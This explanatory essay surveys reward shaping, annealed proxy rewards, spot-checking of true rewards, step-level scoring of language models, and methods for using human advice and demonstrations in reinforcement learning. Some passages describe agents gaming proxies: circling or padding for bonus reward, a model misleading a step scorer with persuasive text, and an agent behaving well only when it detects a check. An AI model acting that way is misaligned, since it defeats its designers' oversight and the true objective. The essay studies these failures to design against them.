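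Christiano's mixture, (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the proxy, can make copying the faulty record the best policy. Suppose the proxy is the share of the ten choices that match the record. Opening the lock then earns (1 − β) + 0.9β, and copying the record earns β. Copying is better only while β is above 10/11, or about 0.91, so opening the lock is already the better policy for nearly the whole schedule.

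An agent that copied the record during the early phase may still never discover this. Suppose it chooses the record's option with probability 0.97 at each step and each of the other three with probability 0.01. It then corrects the seventh choice while keeping the other nine about once in 132 attempts, which is often enough for the algorithm to reinforce the correction. If further training raises the 0.97 to 0.9997 and lowers each alternative to 0.0001, the agent makes this correction only about once in 10,000 attempts. The schedule for β therefore matters less than whether the agent is still trying alternatives while β falls.

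The bicycle would probably be a harder case. When the progress bonus disappears, circling earns nothing, but the agent has never reached the goal, so it has no evidence that anything else would earn more. It has learned to balance, which is useful. A designer using this bonus would do better to remove it once the agent sometimes reaches the goal than to remove it on a fixed schedule.

With annealing, the designer must also choose how long to train after β reaches 0. The objective is correct from then on, but the policy still reflects the proxy until the agent has had enough experience of the true reward to change it. With potential-based shaping, the objective ranks policies correctly throughout training.

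### A costly reward computed only sometimes

In Christiano's semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the learner receives an easily obtained proxy reward on every attempt and the true reward, which is harder to obtain, on only some. A learner that used the proxy whenever the true reward was missing would mostly be maximising the proxy.

A standard statistical correction, known as a control variate, avoids this. Let H be the proxy score of an attempt, R its true reward, and p the probability that the designer checks it. The learner uses H when there is no check and H + (R − H)/p when there is. On average it receives

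(1 − p)H + p[H + (R − H)/p] = R.

So the proxy doesn't affect the average reward, however bad it is. If the designer checks one attempt in ten, and the agent scores 1 on the proxy but earns a true reward of 0, the learner receives 1 on nine attempts and −9 on the tenth. The average is 0, the same as the true reward.

A good proxy reduces noise. Suppose an attempt deserves a true reward of 1. Without a proxy, the learner counts checked attempts ten times over and the rest as 0, which gives a variance of 9. With a proxy score of 0.8, the variance falls to 0.36, which is 25 times lower. With the proxy that the agent had fooled, the variance is 9 again. The proxy's accuracy therefore affects how much noise it removes, but the objective stays the same.

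This depends on checking attempts at random, in a way the agent can't predict or detect. An agent that could recognise a check might behave well during it and exploit the proxy the rest of the time. The correction would then average the true reward of only the checked attempts.

Shah's worry about relying on a few evaluations is justified for rare behaviour. If an exploit appears in one attempt in 1,000 and the designer checks one attempt in ten, a check will catch it about once in 10,000 attempts. But if training reinforces the exploit, it becomes more common, and by the time it appears in a tenth of attempts, a check will catch it about once in 100. So an exploit can't easily become common without being caught, as long as the true reward can detect it. The scheme protects much less against an act that does serious damage the first time.

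### Step-level rewards for language models

A language model that solves a math problem in several steps may receive a true reward only for its final answer. A developer can give it more to learn from by using a second model to score each step. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, and the language model's action is the next step.

Adding up the step scores is risky for the same reason as the bicycle's bonus. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and each sound step is worth 0.9. A correct four-step solution gets 4 × 0.9 + 1 = 4.6, while a wrong answer after twelve true but pointless steps gets 12 × 0.9 = 10.8. This objective rewards length, so a model that happened to pad its answers during training would learn to pad them more.

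Potential-based shaping instead rewards changes in the score. Let Φ be the estimated probability that the text so far will lead to a correct answer, starting at 0.5 for the bare problem and returning to 0 when the answer is complete. If two useful steps raise Φ to 0.7 and then 0.9, each receives a reward of 0.2. A further step that only restates the last one receives nothing. When the answer is complete, Φ drops by 0.9, and this change is added to the reward for the answer itself, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. A correct answer therefore gets 0.1, for a total of 0.5, and a wrong one gets −0.9, for a total of −0.5. The difference between the two totals is still exactly 1, regardless of padding.

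The final penalty, which subtracts the last step's score, prevents a model from gaining reward by misleading the scorer. Suppose one model is right half the time and its last step scores 0.5, while another is right 30% of the time but writes so persuasively that its last step scores 0.95. Without the penalty, the first model averages 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the second averages 0.3 + 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.75. With the penalty, they average 0 and −0.2, so the more accurate model gets the higher reward.

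If the training algorithm samples several answers to the same problem and compares only their total rewards, a correctly built potential changes every total by the same amount, so it has no effect. To benefit from the potential, the developer needs an algorithm that credits each step separately. Without one, a step-level reward can speed up learning only by changing the objective, and it then needs the same annealing or checks against the true reward as any other proxy.

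## Advice added to reward compared with advice about actions

A potential scores states, but people tend to give advice about actions, such as "turn right here" or "stop pushing that way". A designer can reward the agent for following the advice, or leave the reward unchanged and make the agent more likely to choose the advised action. Researchers have tried both methods with the same advice, including wrong advice.

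*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) sets three requirements for a method that adds advice to the reward. It should accept any rewards for actions that an adviser specifies, keep the optimal policy the same, and speed up learning when the advice is good. Potential-based shaping meets the second requirement, but someone must first express the advice as a potential, which may be difficult or impossible.

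### Learning a potential from advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2015, called dynamic potential-based advice, in which the agent works out the potential for itself. The adviser supplies a payment R_advice(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The agent keeps a table Φ(s, a) and updates it after every move as if minus the payment were a reward:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −R_advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ].

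Here a′ is the action the agent takes next, and β sets the size of each update. The agent then adds F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) to its real reward.

Once the table has converged, the bracket averages zero. Because of the minus sign, F then averages exactly R_advice(s, a), so the agent receives the adviser's reward as a change in potential.

With good advice, the method works. Behboudian and colleagues repeated two of the original tests, comparing the advised agent with plain Sarsa, which resembles Q-learning but updates towards the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next. In one test, the agent crosses a 20×20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. It receives a reward of 1 for arriving and nothing before that, and the adviser gives 1 for every move right or down. In the other, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps, and the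 adviser gives 0.1 for a push towards the side where the pole is leaning. The advised agent learned faster than Sarsa in both tests, averaged over 50 runs on the grid and 30 with the cart.

### The step that fails

An ordinary potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. A potential that also depends on the action lowers the values of some actions more than others, so the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing them.

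Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the amount to add back was the table's initial value, Φ₀(s, a). If the table starts at zero, there is nothing to add, and the agent can simply take the action with the highest shaped estimate. But the shaping rewards cancel from the moment the agent takes an action, and what remains is the table's value at that moment:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a),

where Q is the expected real reward, Q′ is the expected shaped reward and t is the current time. The initial value is right only for the first action of training. Harutyunyan is one of the authors of the paper that reports the error.

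A machine with two buttons shows the damage. "Finish" gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, while "wait" gives no reward and changes nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.3, waiting once before finishing is worth 0.3, so the agent should finish immediately. If a bad adviser adds a reward of 1 for every wait, waiting forever is worth 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + … ≈ 1.43. This is more than the 1 for finishing, so the agent never finishes. Its table then holds −1.43 for "wait" and 0 for "finish". Adding these to the totals of 1.43 and 1 gives the true values, 0 for waiting forever and 1 for finishing.

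Behboudian and colleagues ran much the same test on a 2×2 grid, again with γ = 0.3 and an adviser who gave a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. The agent with the original method never settled on the shortest route. They then raised the initial rate of random actions from 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5 to check whether the agent had stopped exploring too soon, but it still failed. An agent that added back the current table found the shortest route.

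The corrected method lost the benefit of good advice, however. When the adviser on the 2×2 grid paid for moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The update rule explains why. After each move, Q′ changes in proportion to

R + γ[Q′(s′, a′) + Φ(s′, a′)] − [Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a)].

An unadvised Sarsa agent would make the same correction if its estimates were Q′ + Φ, the sum that the corrected agent uses to choose actions. The corrected agent therefore learns like an unadvised one, except that its estimates also shift whenever Φ does. Since Φ starts at zero and falls for every action that the adviser rewards, the shift lowers the estimates for the good actions. *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the study, reports that the agent began to find the best route only after about 50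 attempts, when the table had nearly stopped changing.

### Why wrong advice is the decisive test

The original method had been tested only with good advice, which cannot reveal this error. If the advised actions are also the best ones, an agent that pursues the added reward for following advice behaves the same as one that pursues the task. Their behaviour differs only where the advice conflicts with the task, so a tester has to create such a conflict deliberately. The advice was a hint if the agent, given enough training, still reaches the policy it would have learned alone, but it has become part of the objective if the agent settles on the advised actions instead.

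The test works only if the wrong advice is strong enough. If the adviser on the two-button machine added 0.5 per wait instead of 1, waiting forever would total only 0.71, and the agent would finish immediately. The added reward would still be part of its objective, but a test with this adviser would not detect this, and neither would a test with the small bonus on the ten-choice lock. A careful tester therefore repeats the test with larger added rewards. If the advice is a real hint, making the wrong advice stronger may delay the agent for longer, but it does not change what the agent eventually learns to do.

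An agent can also fail the test because it has stopped trying alternatives, like the agent that kept copying the faulty lock record. The runs with more random actions make insufficient exploration a much less likely explanation of the result on the 2×2 grid.

### Tilting the choice and leaving the reward alone

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping or PIES, keeps the two kinds of payment in separate tables. Q estimates future real reward, and A estimates future payments from the adviser. (The original version stores A with the opposite sign.) After each move the agent makes two updates:

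Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

A(s, a) ← A(s, a) + β [ R_advice(s, a) + γA(s′, a′) − A(s, a) ].

The tables meet only when the agent chooses. Apart from occasional random actions, it takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each attempt, so a larger C keeps the advice in use for longer. Once ξ reaches zero, the agent chooses by real reward alone.

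On the two-button machine, an agent with accurate estimates keeps waiting as long as ξ is above 0.7. It finishes on its third attempt with C = 5 and on its seventeenth with C = 50. If the adviser gave a reward of 100 for each wait, the agent with C = 50 would not finish until its fifty-first attempt, when ξ reaches zero. The stronger advice delays finishing by 34 attempts but does not change the agent's final behavior.

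The separation also limits the lasting effect of bad advice. Suppose a PIES agent follows the faulty record of the ten-choice lock and never finds the right code. Every attempt earns 0, so its estimates of real reward all stay at zero, and it goes back to guessing when ξ reaches zero. The agent has wasted these attempts, but it hasn't learned a tendency to copy the record, as a policy trained on a bonus would have.

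Behboudian and colleagues found that PIES met all three requirements on the 2×2 grid. It reached the shortest route despite the bad adviser and learned a little faster with the good one. Plain Sarsa needs only a few attempts on this grid, so there was little room for improvement. On the 20×20 grid and the cart task, good advice gave a clearer gain over both plain Sarsa and the corrected potential method. PIES also learned faster than plain Sarsa on a task added in the journal version, in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gather enough speed to climb another.

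They chose C separately for each task from a short list of values. On the 2×2 grid the best values were 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, but a designer who knew whether the advice was good would hardly need the method. However, the journal version reports that an agent with bad advice and C = 50 also recovered soon after the advice ran out, so a poor choice of C slowed the agent without changing the result.

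The guarantee for PIES has a condition inherited from Sarsa, which reaches the best policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state while gradually taking fewer random actions. No agent can do that in a large task, and advice that steers an agent away from a good region for most of training may leave it with no estimate of that region's value.

### Feedback from human trainers

The idea of using advice only in the choice of action is older than PIES. Knox, who later worked on the audit of driving rewards, and Peter Stone had developed a system called TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. The system learns to predict the person's signal, H(s, a), for any action. In a further study, Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, combined these predictions with a reward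 for the task itself. They tried eight methods on a single task. Four of the approaches they studied are:

- Reward shaping adds a multiple of H to the reward.
- Value augmentation adds it to the estimates of future reward.
- Action biasing adds it to the estimates only at the moment of choice, as PIES does with A.
- Control sharing lets the action with the highest H win outright with some probability, and otherwise leaves the choice to the learner.

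In each case the influence of H fades during training. Combined methods did better than either human feedback or reinforcement learning alone, both in total reward during training and in final performance. Action biasing and control sharing did particularly well. In the 2010 study, the person finished training the agent before the task reward began. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) had the agent learn from both at once, and its results again favoured these two methods. Knox and Stone's explanation, which also fits the results for PIES, is that an agent whose reward is left unchanged learns accurate estimates from its own experience, however much weight it gives the advice.

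This is useful independent support, particularly because the feedback came from people. But unlike A, H predicts only the immediate signal, not the approval that an action might bring later.

### Feedback as a label on an action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), objected that action biasing still turns a person's "right" or "wrong" into a payment, and that somebody must decide how large the payment should be. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each signal as evidence about which action is best. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, and let C now stand for the probability that a label is correct. The probability that the action is a good one is then

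C^Δ / ( C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ ).

At C = 0.8, one "right" label gives 0.8, and two give 0.94. At C = 0.5, the labels are no better than coin tosses, so the formula always gives 0.5.

If each state has only one best action, Advise turns the labels into a probability for each action and multiplies it by the probability the agent has worked out from reward. Suppose the agent can go left or right, and its experience gives left a probability of 90 percent. One label marking right as the correct action gives right a probability of 80 percent. The products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for left and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for right, so the agent still goes left 69 percent of the time. An agent with no experience of its own would go right 80 percent of the time.

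A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, objected that counting labels turns them into values. Δ is a number, but it is still a hint because the agent never adds it to its reward, so it is not part of the total that the agent learns to maximise.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three of Knox and Stone's methods on two small games. In Pac-Man, the agent played on a 5×5 grid with two food pellets and a ghost. In Frogger, a frog crossed a 4×4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. Winning either game earned 500 points and losing cost 500. A program replaced the human trainer and supplied labels from a hand-made list of best actions, with a chosen frequency and error rate. The scores below are averages over 300 attempts, on a scale from 0 for an agent without advice to 1 for the highest possible reward. Pac-Man comes first in each pair.

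| Method | Every action labelled, all correct | Every action labelled, 55% correct | One in ten labelled, all correct | Half labelled, 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
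| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |

(The original table's headings swap the settings of the two middle conditions, but the paper's text makes clear which is which.)

Action biasing beat reward shaping in all eight comparisons, although most of the gaps were smaller than the reported standard deviations. Control sharing did worse than reward shaping in all eight, even though, like action biasing, it leaves the reward unchanged. So applying advice to the choice of action instead of the reward does not guarantee faster learning. Under control sharing, the agent's own estimates have no effect whenever the adviser has control, which hurts performance when the adviser is often wrong.

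Reward shaping could trap the agent in loops, a smaller version of the bicycle's circling, and the averages only partly show this. In Frogger, any bonus above 1 point per label could make the agent loop endlessly, so Griffith and colleagues had to keep the bonus at 1, compared with 100 for action biasing. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near.

The researchers tuned the three older methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings in the other tests, which favours Advise. They also gave Advise the true error rate. When they instead set the assumed reliability of the labels to 55 percent and the true figure was 80 percent, Advise did little better than an agent without advice. When they set it to 100 percent, Advise learned faster on these two games, though they warn that trusting the labels too much can lead to a worse policy, especially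 when labels are rare.

None of these conditions matches the bad-advice test, in which the adviser on the 2×2 grid was wrong in the same way every time. A trainer who is right 55 percent of the time makes random errors, which tend to average out. After 101 labels for the same action, the majority is correct about 84 percent of the time. But if Advise assumed 80 percent reliability and collected a net ten "right" labels for a bad action, it would put the odds in favour of that action at 4^10 to 1, about a million to one. More such labels would raise the odds further, and Advise has no schedule for withdrawing them, so it could well fail the test even though the advice doesn't change its reward. Keeping advice out of the reward is therefore not enough. The adviser's influence on the choice of action also has to end, or the agent's experience has to be able to outweigh it.

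### Larger tasks and real advisers

PIES was tested with bad advice on a grid with four squares, and its tests on larger tasks used only good advice. Griffith and colleagues' results suggest that fading schedules will be hard to set in larger tasks. They extended Frogger to a 6×6 grid with four cars, which has 33,360 states, and ran it for 50,000 attempts with the settings from the small version. Advise still helped. Action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping had almost no effect, because their influence faded long before the agent had learned much. Slowing the fading to suit a larger task also prolongs the harm if the advice is wrong.

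The switch from following advice to following the agent's own estimates can depend on confidence instead of a fixed schedule. *Instructing a Reinforcement Learner* (2011) describes an agent that learns to move objects of different shapes and weights up a slope by pushing them or carrying them in one or both arms. An instructor occasionally names the best method, and a simple classifier extends each instruction to similar situations. The agent follows the classifier only while the classifier is confident and the agent's own estimate is still unsettled, so it can eventually overrule a faulty instructor. It learned the task in about 2,000 attempts, compared with more than 10,000 for an agent that obeyed the same instructions but did not generalise from them. Both agents received the same reward, −1 per step. The instructions were correct, so the experiment did not test how well the agent overrules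 bad ones.

Most of these agents use tables or fairly simple estimates. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz extended Griffith and colleagues' approach to neural networks, one of which learns how reliable each label is. Their method works with any off-policy algorithm, and in simulation it matched or beat the alternatives on average. It is unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to a basic policy-gradient method, because such a method has no separate estimate of real reward to return to when the advice stops.

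The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) reports that a later study confirmed Advise with human trainers. But it also describes evidence that people judge an action against the agent's current ability, so they praise a mediocre move from a beginner and stop praising it as the agent improves. Advise would count the early praise as evidence that the move is the best one available, so a trainer can consistently mislead it without making any mistakes. In experiments with simulated feedback, whether an algorithm converged depended critically on whether the feedback had the meaning that the algorithm assumed.

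## Demonstrations as evidence of the goal and of the means

A trainer who labels an action "right" may like it for its own sake or only because it helps achieve a goal. The same ambiguity applies to everything a demonstrator does. Someone who shows a robot how to make tea may lift the kettle with the left hand, warm the pot and leave out the milk, and the recording doesn't show which of these choices are part of what the person wanted and which are just how the person happened to make the tea.

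### Two readings of one recording

On the goal reading, the demonstrations define success. The objective is some quantity J(π, D) that the designer calculates from the policy π and the demonstrations D, with no other standard to check it against. Three families of methods work this way:

- Behaviour cloning maximises the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's actions, usually as the sum of log π(a | s) over every recorded state s and action a.
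- Adversarial imitation trains a second program, the discriminator, to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and rewards the agent for fooling it.
- Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that the demonstrator's behaviour would roughly maximise, and then trains the agent to maximise that.

If we treat demonstrations as evidence of the means, the designer specifies a reward R separately, and the objective is E[R] whatever the demonstrations contain. The demonstrations affect only how the algorithm searches, so the agent can depart from them whenever another behavior yields more reward.

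The test with wrong advice also applies to demonstrations. If replacing them with recordings of someone who does the task differently would change which policies are optimal, they are part of the goal. Otherwise, they are a hint. The name of the technique doesn't determine which they are, because behaviour cloning can be the whole of training or just a way to prepare a policy for reinforcement learning. IRL lets the agent depart from the demonstrator's actions but not from the inferred goal, so the demonstrations are still part of the goal.

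Treating demonstrations as evidence of the goal has an advantage when nobody can write down the reward. If no discriminator can tell the agent from the expert, the agent is about as good as the expert, but no better, by any standard that a discriminator could have learned to detect.

### The block tower

Christiano gives an example in which the two readings lead to opposite behaviour. An expert stacks blocks quickly, and the tower stays up 99 percent of the time. The agent is clumsier, and its tower always falls if it stacks at that speed. The agent would do best to stack slowly, which the expert never does.

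An imitator has little reason to discover this. One common measure of mismatch is the average of log(agent's probability ÷ expert's probability) over the things the agent does. An agent that always stacks fast and fails scores ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6, because the expert fails this way once in a hundred attempts. An agent that succeeds by stacking slowly scores infinity, because the expert never stacks slowly. By this measure, the agent that always fails is a far better imitator than the one that succeeds.

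Now suppose a separate reward is 1 for a standing tower, and that slow stacking works 95 percent of the time for this agent. Its average reward is then 0.95 for slow stacking and 0 for fast stacking. The agent can still learn from the demonstration which block goes where, but it should choose its speed based on the reward instead.

IRL does not combine the advantages of both, because the expert's behaviour gives little information about the choice the agent faces. Suppose a standing tower earns a reward of 1 and each minute of building subtracts c. The expert can build in one minute with a 99 percent chance of success, or in five minutes with certainty, and prefers the fast method whenever c is above 0.0025. The agent can only build slowly, taking ten minutes with a 95 percent chance of success. At c = 0.01, its expected reward for building is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, so it should build. At c =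 0.2, the expected reward is 0.95 − 2 = −1.05, so it should leave the blocks alone. The expert would use the fast method in both cases.

Christiano considers asking the expert to work in a way that the agent can copy. Working this way may be harder than the task itself, since the expert would need a good understanding of what the agent can and can't do.

### The same Atari demonstrations in both roles

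Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used one set of recordings both to prepare a policy and to help define its reward. They trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. Training went as follows:

1. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game, and the agent learned to imitate them.
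2. The agent played, and an annotator looked at pairs of clips from its play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the better one.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices.
4. The agent trained on the demonstrations again, now with rewards from the model. It then played for 50 million steps and learned from the model's rewards, while the annotator compared new clips and the model kept learning.

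The model predicts that the annotator will prefer the first of two clips with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the clips. For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73 percent. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons. In most runs the annotator was a program that compared clips by the hidden game score, which let the researchers run many experiments and check the learned reward against the true one.

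The demonstrations supplied the starting policy, which is a hint. In some runs they also supplied "autolabels". Ibarz and colleagues paired each clip from the agent's early play with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as preferred. This added 1,000 comparisons to the full schedule without extra human labeling, and made the demonstrations evidence about the goal.

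The remaining use of the demonstrations was a penalty that applied throughout training. In each recorded state, the agent was penalized unless it rated the expert's action higher than every other action by a margin of 1. The researchers had scaled the model's rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05 per step, so the margin was twenty times that standard deviation. The agent could still outplay the expert, but the penalty constantly pushed it to rate the expert's choices highest, whatever the reward model predicted.

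The researchers compared four set-ups: imitation alone, comparisons alone, demonstrations with comparisons, and demonstrations with comparisons and autolabels. By the paper's headline count, adding comparisons to demonstrations beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. The clear exception was Private Eye, where comparisons made performance much worse unless the researchers also used autolabels.

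Demonstrations helped most where exploration was hard. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly. In most of the other games demonstrations made no significant difference, and in Enduro they hurt performance because the expert played rather badly.

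Autolabels raised scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but lowered them in Breakout. A strong Breakout player knocks a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. The expert never did this, so the autolabels rewarded play without a tunnel, and the learner treated a limit of the expert's skill as part of the goal.

In a further test, the researchers gradually removed the penalty for departing from the expert. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The penalty was therefore harmful in Enduro, where the expert was weak, but necessary in the other two games, where the agent could not have succeeded alone.

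The table compares the demonstrator's scores with those of agents trained on the full schedule with autolabels. The last column gives scores for the same learning algorithm trained with demonstrations, using the true game score as its reward.

| Game | Demonstrator, average | Demonstrator, best | Agent, learned reward | Agent, true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
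| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman results in two games, Pong and Enduro. On these figures, the agent also outscored the demonstrator in Breakout, though its scores there varied widely between runs. Perfect imitation could not have outscored the demonstrator, so the learned reward must have led the agent to act differently. But the demonstrator was weak in all three games. In the other six, the agent fell well short, reaching 72 percent of the demonstrator's average score in Private Eye, 9 percent in Montezuma's Revenge and less than 1 percent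 in Seaquest.

The learned reward was also fragile. When the researchers trained a new agent on a frozen, fully trained reward model, the agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It found behaviour that earned a high learned reward but a low game score. When comparisons continued, an annotator could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common.

The researchers told human annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the annotators tended to reward what they thought would help. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. The learned goal therefore included the annotators' guesses about means, much as a shaped reward includes its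 designer's guesses.

The experiment is good evidence that the two roles can work together, but it doesn't fully separate them. Every agent with autolabels also started from imitation, so no run shows how much the demonstrations would have helped if they had been used only as evidence of the goal.

### Performing well and teaching well

IRL usually assumes that the demonstrator performs the task as well as possible, as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed that this is often a poor way to teach. A person who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show a robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

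"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models teaching as a game between a person who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't, in which both receive the person's reward. In one example, a person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each, and the robot knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1. The person makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

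Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each is worth 1, so an expert makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The mixed demonstration is therefore better when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5.

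Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a robot watched a path across a grid, inferred which places were valuable and then had to act from a random starting point. An expert path went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there. An instructive path, chosen by an algorithm that accounted for how the robot would make its inference, visited other valuable places too. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and lost less reward after watching instructive paths. It learned more from these paths even though it used ordinary IRL throughout, which assumes that the demonstrator is following an expert path.

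Those demonstrations came from an algorithm, and the evidence about people is mixed. *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, found in two experiments that people change their behaviour when they are teaching a task rather than just performing it, and that standard IRL algorithms learn better as a result. But in the *Show or Tell?* (2020) experiment, most people who taught a game by demonstration simply played for the highest score. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone, and their weaker rounds showed no clear teaching strategy.

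The best demonstration therefore depends on how the learner will use it. A detour that helps an IRL algorithm estimate the reward is wasted movement for a behaviour cloner, which will copy it. An agent with a separate reward could start from the same path and learn to skip the detour.

### If all feedback is evidence about reward

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a framework in which demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and even written reward functions are all evidence about what a person wants. Each is a choice c from a set of options C, and the person tends to choose options that lead to higher reward:

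P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), summing over every option c′ in C.

Here r is a possible reward function, β measures how reliably the person chooses well, and the grounding ψ translates each option into something the robot could do. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which reward functions are likely given the person's choice.

C contains the two clips when a person compares clips, and every path the person could have taken when they give a demonstration. When someone can switch a robot off, the options are to press the button or do nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the path the robot was about to complete. If the person presses the button, the robot can infer that they preferred the path that ends in standing still. A designer's written reward is a choice among the rewards the designer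 could have written, as in inverse reward design.

In experiments, Jeon and colleagues used the framework to let a robot request whichever type of feedback it expected to be most informative. Demonstrations were best early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments. Jeon and colleagues note that Ibarz and colleagues had chosen the same order by hand.

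Goals and hints remain distinct even when a formula treats every kind of input as evidence about the reward, as the ten-choice lock shows. If the agent already knows the lock's reward function, a recording of the correct code can't change its beliefs about the reward. Yet the recording cuts the search from about a million attempts to one. It is useful only for what it shows about the means, which the formula leaves out.

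*Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (Torrey, 2020) builds an agent around this kind of knowledge. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding a rolling skull. The agent watches a demonstration and forms hypotheses about cause and effect, for example that touching the key makes the door openable and that touching the openable door brings success. It then pursues those events without copying the demonstrated actions. The agent learns from separate feedback whether it succeeded, so the demonstration is a hint. It has to learn by practice that touching the skull causes failure, because a successful demonstration never shows this.

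Where the reward is unknown, the framework still separates the reward function r from the path, so the robot can look for a better path to the same reward. How much of a demonstration counts as evidence of the goal depends on the assumed C, ψ and β. For example, if C includes tunnelling in Breakout, an expert who doesn't tunnel provides evidence that tunnelling is undesirable. But tunnelling doesn't belong in C if the expert never thought of it, and its absence is then no evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot can't observe an implicit set of options and may get it wrong, which would make its inference worse.

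### A shortcut nobody takes

Suppose a person always walks round a lawn, which takes six steps, when crossing it would take four. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and β is 1. If the person doesn't mind crossing the lawn, the formula gives a 12 percent chance of walking round. If crossing carries an extra penalty of 4, the chance is 88 percent. A robot that starts by treating these two explanations as equally likely should be 88 percent sure after one walk that the person minds crossing. After ten walks, the odds in favor of that explanation are about 485 million to one.

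The person might instead walk round out of habit, having never considered the lawn. In that case every walk would be certain to go round, whereas if the lawn matters, ten such walks in a row have probability 0.88^10, or about 0.28. The ten walks therefore favour habit by more than three to one. More recordings of the same walk make the robot extremely confident that the lawn matters if it has ruled out habit, but shift it towards habit if it hasn't.

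Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with many combinations of a goal and a way of planning, including wanting to cross the lawn and reliably picking the worse option. Neither observing the person in more environments nor preferring simple explanations can settle which combination is right. The learner needs some assumption about what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from behaviour alone.

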